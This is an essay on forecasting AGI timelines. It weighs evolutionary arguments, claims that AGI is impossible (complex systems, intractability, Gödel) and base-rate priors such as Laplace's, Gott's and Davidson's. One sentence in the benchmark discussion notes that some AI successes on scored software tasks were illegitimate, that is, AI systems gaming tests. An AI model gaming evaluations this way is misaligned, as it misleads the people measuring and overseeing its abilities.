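Intelligence evolved separately in several groups of animals on Earth. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also became highly intelligent. It apparently doesn't take extraordinary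 luck for animals with simple nervous systems to evolve into intelligent ones.

Luck could still have played a large part before or after that stretch. Nervous systems evolved only once, and the wormlike ancestor may have had some obscure, very improbable feature that made later intelligence possible. In slides on the same subject, Shulman also considers the possibility that the hard step was from crow or chimpanzee to human. No other living species has taken that step, but this is only weak evidence that it is hard, because the first species to take it may crowd out the rest. Octopus brains may also work in a way that could never be scaled up to human intelligence.

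The timing of human evolution is evidence of how many very unlikely steps intelligence required. Suppose that it required *n* hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. Among planets that complete all *n*, the chance of having finished within a given fraction of the habitable period is that fraction raised to the power *n*. People appeared with about 1.1 billion of Earth's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years left, so the fraction is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 21 per cent of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did, but with twenty, only about 1 per cent would. Earth's history therefore probably contains few hard steps, and under the same model it is very likely that at most one came after the split between people and chimpanzees. The timing does not limit how unlikely each step was, so even a single step could have had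 odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it. If intelligence was fairly easy to evolve, engineers have some reason to expect that they will eventually succeed unless something stops them. But one version of the argument includes the premise that engineers will probably build human-level AI "before too long" if the problem isn't extremely difficult. Shulman and Bostrom grant this premise without defending it, and it is the only premise in that version about when AI will arrive.

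Predicting the decade in which AGI will arrive would require knowing how much faster engineers search than evolution did, and nobody has measured that ratio. Nervous systems appeared less than a billion years ago, so engineers would need up to a thousand years to repeat evolution's progress if they were a million times faster, and at most ten if they were a hundred million times faster. If engineers instead reran evolution on a computer, Shulman and Bostrom say that a more efficient search might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. At 6.7 years per order of magnitude, the difference between 5 and 25 is 134 years.

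## Conceptual arguments that AGI cannot be built

A sound proof that nobody can build AGI would make these rates irrelevant, because "never" is the only forecast that doesn't depend on assuming a rate.

An argument that AGI cannot be built affects a forecast even if it is only partly convincing. A forecaster who had assumed AGI was possible, and now gives the argument a 20 per cent chance of being sound, should cut by a fifth her probability that AGI will arrive by any given year. Her median moves to the year by which she had previously given AGI a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving, although she has learned nothing about how fast AI is improving.

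A conceptual argument can settle the question of when AGI will arrive only if it shows that AGI can never be built. If it shows only that today's methods can't produce AGI, or that the task is very hard, the date remains open, because people may still succeed with other methods or more time.

### The argument from complex systems

The philosopher Barry Smith and the mathematician Jobst Landgrebe defend "never" in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book of 2022 with a second edition in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case and answer objections to it. Their argument has four steps:

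1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce the behaviour of such a system, including general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and responds to context. Its parts depend on one another, and it has no stable set of possible states. Mathematicians can model it only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. Landgrebe and Smith think such models are not enough, because intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system working.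 They cite intoxication and psychiatric illness, in which a partial disturbance of the brain does serious harm.

The third step makes the argument independent of hardware. If nobody can write down the model or obtain it from data, there is no model to run, so no amount of compute would be enough. It would then be pointless to ask whether the thresholds in Biological Anchors are too high or too low.

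Landgrebe and Smith made an earlier, more testable version of the argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that AGI would have to emulate the kind of behaviour that occurs in human dialogue, and that no program can do this because no mathematical model of that behaviour can exist. They allowed for useful dialogue systems that fall far short of AGI, so today's chatbots don't refute them outright. But a chatbot is a mathematical model that produces dialogue, so the argument now depends on what else it would have to do to count as emulating a person. The 2026 paper accepts that language models are partial models of a complex system, for instance of mostly correct syntax, but denies that anyone can model the whole system.

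### A gamble that most players lose

The argument centers on a formal property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. In a bottle of still water at a constant temperature, a single molecule spends equal time in equal-sized parts of the bottle over a long time, so averages over its history match averages over all the molecules at one moment. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, and what happens to one case can depend on its own past.

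Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6.

average factor = (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05

typical factor = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

Average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, while the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After two rounds, a player who starts with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is more than $13,000 and the median player has about 50 cents, because a few big winners hold nearly all the wealth.

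AI developers train a system to make its average error on past examples as small as possible. The theory that links this average to later performance assumes that new examples come from the same distribution, so each kind of case turns up as often as it did before. According to Landgrebe and Smith, human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, so the new cases always come from a different distribution. If they are right, a small error in training doesn't guarantee anything about what the system will do later.

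### Does a shift in the data prevent success?

The gamble supports a weaker conclusion than this. Wealth in it is non-ergodic, but because the coin never changes, anyone who has watched a few hundred rounds can estimate the two factors and their odds, then calculate how wealth will be spread after any number of rounds. That person can also play well without predicting individual tosses. Staking a quarter of one's wealth each time, instead of all of it, changes the factors to 1.125 and 0.9, and the typical factor to about 1.006. The median player's $100 then grows to about $186 in 100 rounds.

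Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say that its regularity doesn't carry over to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent modelling. The argument also depends on the claim that complex systems have too few stable patterns for anyone to learn, which the formal definitions don't establish.

The lack of a guarantee that a system will succeed also does not mean that it will certainly fail. Suppose a system errs on 2 per cent of familiar cases, and 5 per cent of the cases it handles in use are of an unfamiliar kind. Even if it gets every unfamiliar case wrong, its total error rate is 6.9 per cent. The damage from a shift depends on the size of the shift and on how much of the old knowledge still applies, and both have to be measured.

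A defender can answer that the unfamiliar cases are the ones that matter. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and a system that handled 95 per cent of a job but always failed at the new part would not be AGI. This standard is fair, but showing that AGI is impossible still requires evidence that machines must fail at the new part, beyond the fact that it is new.

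People face the same shift, because their experience and the evolution that shaped their brains also come from the past. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain copes, and as materialists they deny that anything non-physical is involved. So a finite physical object deals with non-ergodic surroundings that, on their account, nobody could adequately model in mathematics. They reply in effect that a computer can only run models, whereas a brain does something else. But a program can act well in its surroundings without containing a forecast of them. The rule of staking a quarter, for example, fits in one line of code and doesn't forecast the tosses.

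### Matching the brain without copying it

The brain itself might also need modelling. Rapaport (2023) reviews the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* and finds that the four steps leave out the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, rejects this premise. He says one system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. Two programs that sort a list by different methods simulate each other but don't emulate each other. For most purposes AGI needs only to simulate human intelligence, and its ability needs only to fall somewhere within the human range, not match any particular person's.

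The book also holds machines to a higher standard than people meet. It requires self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. As Rapaport observes, human drivers lack that reliability. The useful comparison is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

The evidence from intoxication shows that a brain works badly when something disturbs part of it, but it doesn't supply the missing premise. Similarly, water in the fuel stops a petrol engine, but that doesn't show that every vehicle needs petrol. Someone could still argue that general intelligence, unlike sorting or driving, depends on so much of the brain and body that no other design could produce it. That is a substantial hypothesis about intelligence, and the mathematics of complex systems neither proves nor disproves it.

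Rapaport's other main objection bears directly on timing. The book claims that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model. To show that AGI can never be built, it would also have to prove that no other type can exist, and he finds no such proof. The later paper offers only the belief that the human mind cannot create the mathematics required. Without a proof, the argument shows at most that AGI cannot be built with present mathematics, and AGI might come whenever somebody finds a better kind. Rapaport also notes that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those nobody can model predictively, while a textbook it cites describes them as algorithmic. If being impossible to model is part of the definition, the first step of the argument already assumes what the second is meant to prove.

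### The reply to universality

By Deutsch's principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so the principle seems to refute the whole case that AGI cannot be built. Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. First, they call the principle an unproven conjecture about physics. Second, they argue that a simulation needs the right equations and starting conditions, which for a brain would mean the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. Third, even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it couldn't forecast an open environment.

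The first answer leaves open whether the principle is true, so it can't establish "never". The second is a good reply to the view that universality brings AGI within reach, but it changes the thesis. The paper's abstract calls AGI mathematically impossible, while its discussion describes models that people cannot obtain in practice. The second answer also assumes that a useful simulation must track every particle. According to the paper, heating a bottle of water makes the motion of its particles non-ergodic, yet a cook can predict roughly when the water will boil without knowing where any molecule is. It is unknown whether brains allow a similar shortcut, though the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom collected, which count operations per neuron, assume that they do.

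The third answer fails if AGI means matching people. A person also experiences only one path through a non-ergodic world and can't forecast an open environment either. A machine that did whatever one competent person would do would have human-level intelligence, even if it forecast poorly.

A similar dispute concerns neural networks. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem doesn't show that training will find that network, and that it applies only to a fixed function, whereas the right response to a situation may change. They are right that the theorem leaves this open. Proving that a suitable network exists is much easier than finding it, as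 with the one-megabyte files that might contain an AGI.

### What the tests can and can't show

The remaining objection to the claim that AGI can never be built is that AI systems keep scoring higher on tests. Landgrebe and Smith respond by listing faulty tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems scored near 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions had been in their training data.

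A later test, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that its paper describes as unavailable to the public. When it was released, leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on it, while comparable models had scored above 70 per cent on the older test. According to the paper, the new tasks are also longer and harder, so memorised answers explain only part of the drop.

Other kinds of test have different faults. When researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects in all circumstances whether a model has already seen a question. On Chatbot Arena, where the public chooses between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. AI systems that grade answers tend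 to favour longer ones. Landgrebe and Smith see all of this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

Leaked answers raise a model's score, but other faults lower it, since some of the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected working solutions. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a faulty test can't show that a machine lacks the ability being tested, but they expect tests with fresh, hidden material to show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this conflicts with their own example, because a system with no ability to handle unseen code should score about zero, and the leading models solved nearly a quarter of the problems. If they mean that the systems relied on familiar patterns within the unseen code, they need to say how unfamiliar a problem must be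 to count as new, since people use familiar patterns too.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. METR's long time horizons come mostly from software tasks that a computer can score, and some of the successes behind them were illegitimate. Everyday work is a better source of new problems, since employees bring questions whose answers nobody has published. The much shorter horizons that Naam reports from inside OpenAI fit the suspicion that tests overstate AI's abilities. But these are one company's own figures, and they still show considerable success on unpublished problems. Showing that AGI cannot be built requires evidence of a limit that no system will pass, and lower scores on harder or newer tasks aren't such evidence, especially if the scores keep rising.

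### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a different argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and that some program could therefore do what people do, but they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program in a realistic time by learning from data. They conclude that an AI built within "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

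They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has flawless records of what people do in all sorts of situations, and may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of up to *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. With enough memory for a program of a given size, she must find an algorithm *A* for which

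P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The vertical bars count the members of a set, so the first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia only has to beat that rate by ε(n), which can be small but can't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. Her method can also fail often, as long as it has a reasonable chance of success. Van Rooij and colleagues set the requirement this low so that a proof of difficulty would apply even more strongly to real engineers.

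A problem is intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the input size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings labelled 0 or 1, together with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The rest of the proof shows that a solution to Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve the puzzle:

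1. Suppose that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat the process many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So the fast method can't exist if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

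van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions. They expect AI systems to go on making errors in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look, and call such systems "decoys". If a system seems very human-like, they say, its examiners haven't tested it critically enough. Nor would it help to build language, reasoning and perception separately, since a fast way of making the parts and putting them together would be a fast way of making the whole.

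### Guerzhoy's objection

The problem is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method for learning human behaviour might work on human behaviour and fail on the labelled strings in the puzzle. The main text of the paper presenting the proof describes the data as records of what people do, but its appendix requires the method to succeed on any data that a fast process can generate. The proof therefore establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists had known in outline since the 1980s.

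The objection can be tested by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with another subject, since nothing in the proof depends on people. If the new subject is the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same reasoning implies that no system can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. Guerzhoy also gives an easier task, separating pictures whose average brightness is above the middle of the scale from those below it, which a beginner could program in a few minutes.

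Human behaviour is highly structured, just as photographs are. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A family of problems can be intractable as a whole while many of its members are easy, so the argument depends on where human behaviour falls within the family. This also undermines the claim that real engineers must have a harder task than Dr Ingenia. Her perfect data make her task easier, but having to handle every possible pattern makes it harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

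Van Rooij had already stressed one possible answer, that the patterns in the proof aren't completely arbitrary because a fast process must generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes very little. It still allows cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data and are quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to learn from examples. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles a hash function.

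A better answer starts from a remark in the original paper. People with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so records of their behaviour could include patterns that no method can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. If the records include the working on paper, the pattern may become easy to learn, and if they leave it out, the task is no longer a sensible test of intelligence. Suppose a woman encrypts her letters with a secret pad of random numbers. A machine that sees only the letters can't learn to predict what she will write. Her husband can't either, and that doesn't make him less intelligent than other people.

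To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no learning method suits it. Every method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. The first networks to do well on photographs had a design suited to images. A design equally suited to human behaviour might exist, though engineers may never find it. In his 2026 reply, published in the same journal as the proof, Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and he agrees with his opponents that nobody has proved it inevitable.

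Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a more general difficulty. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced people. If producing beings with human abilities is intractable for any physical process, then either NP-hard problems can be solved quickly or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. As Shulman and Bostrom showed, our existence can't rule out the second possibility. The argument doesn't refute the theorem about Dr Ingenia either, because evolution didn't work from records of human behaviour. But it does show that learning from such records isn't the only way to produce a mind.

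Even a correct proof wouldn't support the phrase "the next few decades". Intractability describes how fast the number of steps grows as *n* increases, not how many steps are needed at any particular *n*. A method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps counts as intractable, but it needs only about 22,000 steps when *n* is 10,000. To get from the theorem to a number of years, van Rooij and colleagues would have to say how complex human situations are, how many steps learning would take at that level, and how fast computers will become, none of which the theorem provides.

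### The argument from Gödel

Another, much older mathematical argument against thinking machines starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system that follows mechanical rules and includes enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Turing replied to a version of the argument in 1950, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas published his own version in 1961. Lucas argued that a machine is equivalent to such a system, and that a person can see that the unproved statement is true. He concluded that a person can do something the machine can't, whichever machine one chooses. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument, and Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still counts it among the serious challenges to the computational view of the mind.

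The argument tacitly assumes that a running program resembles a logically omniscient system, one that accepts everything that follows from its axioms and never contradicts itself. Real programs are not like this. The arithmetic that runs a chatbot follows exact rules, but the chatbot's statements are not theorems derived from axioms. It can assert a falsehood, contradict itself and then accept a correction. Gödel's theorem limits only what a consistent system can prove, so it does not limit what a fallible program can guess, argue for or come to believe.

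People are fallible in the same way. To see that the unproved statement is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows how to check this for a system as complicated as a mind. Another well-known rejoinder uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody concludes that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else.

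## Dates from general rules of probability with very little data

If no proof rules AGI out, a forecaster who distrusts every trend and every estimate of the brain's computing power can still use general rules of probability that rely only on how long people have been trying to build AGI. These rules come closer than anything else to getting a date from philosophy alone.

### Laplace's rule of succession

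The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, works just as well for a run of failures. Suppose that each year of AI research has the same chance *p* of producing AGI, and that nobody knows what *p* is. Laplace would treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given *p*, the chance of *N* failures in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, and averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1 ÷ (N + 1). In the same way, the chance of N + n failures is 1 ÷ (N + n + 1). Dividing the chance of the longer run by the chance of the shorter one gives the chance that the next *n* years will also fail:

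P(no AGI in the next n years) = (N + 1) ÷ (N + n + 1)

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, or years without AGI, since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. The chance of ten more failures in a row is then 71 ÷ 81, or 88 per cent, which leaves a 12 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The chance of 74 more is 71 ÷ 145, or 49 per cent, which leaves a 51 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2100.

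These figures depend heavily on the starting year. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which predates his compute-based model, Davidson (2021) suggests every starting year in the table except 2012, when AlexNet's success drew researchers to deep learning.

| Count begins | Reason for starting there | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers try to represent reasoning in symbols | 3% | 16% | 2403 |
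| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% | 47% | 2108 |
| 1956 | AI becomes a research field | 12% | 51% | 2097 |
| 2000 | A billion dollars buys roughly the brain's processing speed | 27% | 73% | 2053 |
| 2012 | Deep learning takes off | 40% | 83% | 2041 |

Starting the count a year later brings the median date forward by exactly a year. Someone who starts in 2012 in effect assumes that earlier failures are almost no evidence about the chance of success now, presumably because the older methods could never have worked. That may be true, but it is a claim about AI that doesn't follow from Laplace's rule.

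Davidson's main objection is that the rule makes early success too likely. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The probabilities also depend on the length of a trial, with the ten-year figure falling to 83 per cent if each trial lasts two years and rising to 99 per cent if each lasts a month.

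The length of a trial matters less as failures accumulate. By the end of 2026, the chance of AGI within ten years is 12.5 per cent with monthly trials and 12.3 per cent with yearly trials. The excessive optimism about the first year still matters, because starting with a lower chance would give a lower forecast today.

### Gott's rule and Lindy's Law

The astrophysicist Gott (1993) derived almost the same formula from a different argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and cosmologists have since assumed that people don't occupy a special place in it. Gott extended this assumption to time. If there is nothing special about when someone observes a thing, the observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime.

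Suppose that something has lasted *T* years. It will last at least *t* more only if the *T* years make up no more than T ÷ (T + t) of its whole lifetime. Since every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of this is the fraction itself:

P(it lasts at least t more years) = T ÷ (T + t)

The chance is one half when *t* equals *T*, so the median further wait is as long as the time already past. It is three quarters when *t* is *T* ÷ 3, so the wait has a 25 per cent chance of ending within a third of the time already past. The popular version is Lindy's Law, the rule that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. Scott Alexander has applied it to the wait for a new paradigm in AI.

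For AGI, Gott's rule uses the length of time people have tried to build it without success. If that period began in 1956 and has lasted 70 years, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 50 per cent by 2096. If it began in 2012 and has lasted 14 years, the rule gives 25 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2040. The medians are a year earlier than those from Laplace's rule, and the two rules agree exactly in the limit where Laplace's trials become infinitely short.

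Gott's assumption fails whenever the observer knows the moment is special. Davidson's example is a building that has stood for a month. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of being gone within another month, but most buildings last far longer.

The derivation also has a gap. An observer who doesn't know a thing's age can reasonably put the chance that it is in the first half of its lifetime at 50 per cent, but learning its age may change that chance. Someone might give even odds that a random stranger is in the first half of life, but not after learning that the stranger is 90. The odds stay the same at every age only if the observer has no idea of the typical lifespan and thinks beforehand that a lifetime of 10 to 100 years is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. Applying the rule to AGI therefore assumes that every timescale is equally plausible for such projects.

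Gott tested the rule, which gives a 95 per cent chance that a thing's remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. In *Space Longevity*, he reports that this held for 94.55 per cent of the world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one of the 313 cases still undecided. But the ranges were very wide. For a leader who had been in office for a year, the rule predicted between nine days and 39 years more. AGI is also a single case, and a rule that works on average across many leaders can still give poor forecasts for particular ones, such as those near the end of a fixed term.

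A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum summary of his work, shows how much an estimate from Gott's rule depends on who counts as an observer. The rule spreads observers evenly over time, but far more people wonder about AGI now than in 1960. If their number doubles every ten years until AGI arrives, about half of all the people who ever wonder about its date will do so in the last ten years. A person picked at random from everyone who ever wonders would then have about an even chance of being within ten years of AGI, whether the field was 30 years old or 300. As with the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends on the choice of group, and the rule provides no way to decide which group is right.

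In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used the same family of probability distributions for a more modest forecast. They predicted when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New Paper*, compares this to predicting when an aeroplane will start taxiing to the runway. The change is sensible, because an event can hardly happen by surprise next month if it would first require years of visible preparation. But the forecast leaves unknown how long AGI would take to arrive once people had that clear idea.

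### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before considering the specific evidence about it. Davidson wanted a prior for AGI that used a little more common sense than Laplace's. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

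His main change was to replace Laplace's 50 per cent for the first year with a much lower figure. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in *F*, the formula in its simplest form becomes:

P(no AGI in the next n years) = (F + N − 1) ÷ (F + N + n − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *F* is 2, and Davidson's central choice was 300. At the end of 2026, with the count starting in 1956, Davidson's choice gives a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and 17 per cent by 2100. Starting in 2012 raises these only to 3.1 and 19 per cent, so the choice of starting year, which had a large effect on Laplace's rule, hardly matters here. Raising *F* from 2 to 300 has the same effect as adding 298 imaginary years of failure to Laplace's count, so a few dozen real ones make little difference.

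The result now depends mostly on *F*. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with four reference classes, sets of past cases that a forecaster expects a new case to resemble.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; perhaps 1 in 300 or, optimistically, 1 in 50 | Most informative |
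| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

Davidson listed 11 past successes in the class he thought most relevant, and they took a median of 75 years. A list of only successes makes research look easier than it is, so he used a more conservative estimate that gave AGI a 25 per cent chance within a century of effort. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

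He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Given no AGI by the end of 2020, that range implied a 1.5 to 8.9 per cent probability of AGI by 2036, with a central estimate of 4.2 per cent. He called all the arguments behind the range "fairly weak". In the comments on his summary, he admitted that knowing AGI hadn't arrived by 2020 might have influenced his choice. If it did, the model counts the same failures twice, once in choosing *F* and again in *N*, and its forecasts are too low.

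A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the model, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. It is odd to suppose that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year. Davidson tested a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements, so the yearly chance starts near zero and rises for some decades before it falls. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25 per cent, and the central forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred.

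The forecast barely changes because this version assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing. A forecaster who claims to know that several are missing would get a much lower probability. Under Laplace's rule, a single missing achievement had a 20 per cent chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036, while three independent ones had a 0.8 per cent chance of all arriving by then (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). A conceptual argument that AI lacks three separate things could therefore change the forecast date far more than another decade of failure would, provided that the three are independent and that people have been looking for them since 1956.

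### Counting research or computing instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also counted a trial each time the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI grew by 1 per cent. He took as normal a growth rate of 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research since 1930. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11 per cent a year, which gives AI about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. This raises the central probability of AGI by 2036 from about 4 to 8 per cent. The increase is smaller than two and a half times because the faster pace also means more failed trials in the past.

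In a third version, each trial is a 1 per cent increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI system. To convert research into compute, Davidson used the AlexNet study that Cotra also relied on. The compute required to match AlexNet's performance had halved about five and a half times in roughly the time it took total researcher-years to double, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. He then assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold by 2036 and that the largest training run would by then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. After combining this with versions based on the lifetime and evolution anchors, he reached a central estimate of 15 per cent.

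The compute version gives nearly four times the probability of the calendar version because it uses forecasts of chip prices and spending rather than elapsed time alone. Someone who adopts its 15 per cent and then raises it because computing is growing quickly has counted that growth twice.

This version also treats past growth strangely. The largest training runs grew about a thousandfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok-3 in early 2025, or about 700 increases of 1 per cent. (Davidson's lower spending assumption had allowed for growth of only about 2,200-fold by 2036.) None of those increases produced AGI, so the model counts each as a failure that lowers the estimated chance of the next one succeeding. Most forecasters would see the same five years as strong evidence of progress, because the systems became so much more capable. The model deliberately excludes that evidence, since its only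 input about the results of AI research is whether AGI has arrived.

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each of the three kinds of trial an initial weight of 30 per cent and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10, then adjusted the weights to reflect that AGI had not yet been developed. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs he considered reasonable gave 1 to 18 per cent for 2036 and 5 to 35 per cent for 2100. He calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

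### A starting point for other evidence

Davidson offers these numbers as a starting point, and they are most useful as a check on confident forecasts. In his model, past failures alone can't push the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent, although people sometimes cite those failures to argue that AGI must be far off. A much lower estimate requires other evidence, or the belief that AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years even before research began.

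The prior also determines how much evidence a confident forecast of early AGI needs. To move from 8 per cent to 90 per cent by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence about a hundred times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Trends in AI performance might be that strong, but this has to be judged separately from the prior. If they are, the exact prior matters much less, since the same evidence would raise a prior of 4 per cent to 81 per cent and a prior of 15 per cent to 95 per cent.

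In a milder example, Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036 and about two thirds by 2100. Transformative AI isn't quite the same as AGI, but the comparison is still useful. Karnofsky's figure for 2036 is close to Davidson's 8 per cent and needs little extra support. To get from Davidson's 20 per cent by 2100 to two thirds, he needs evidence that is about eight times as likely if the technology is coming this century as if it isn't.

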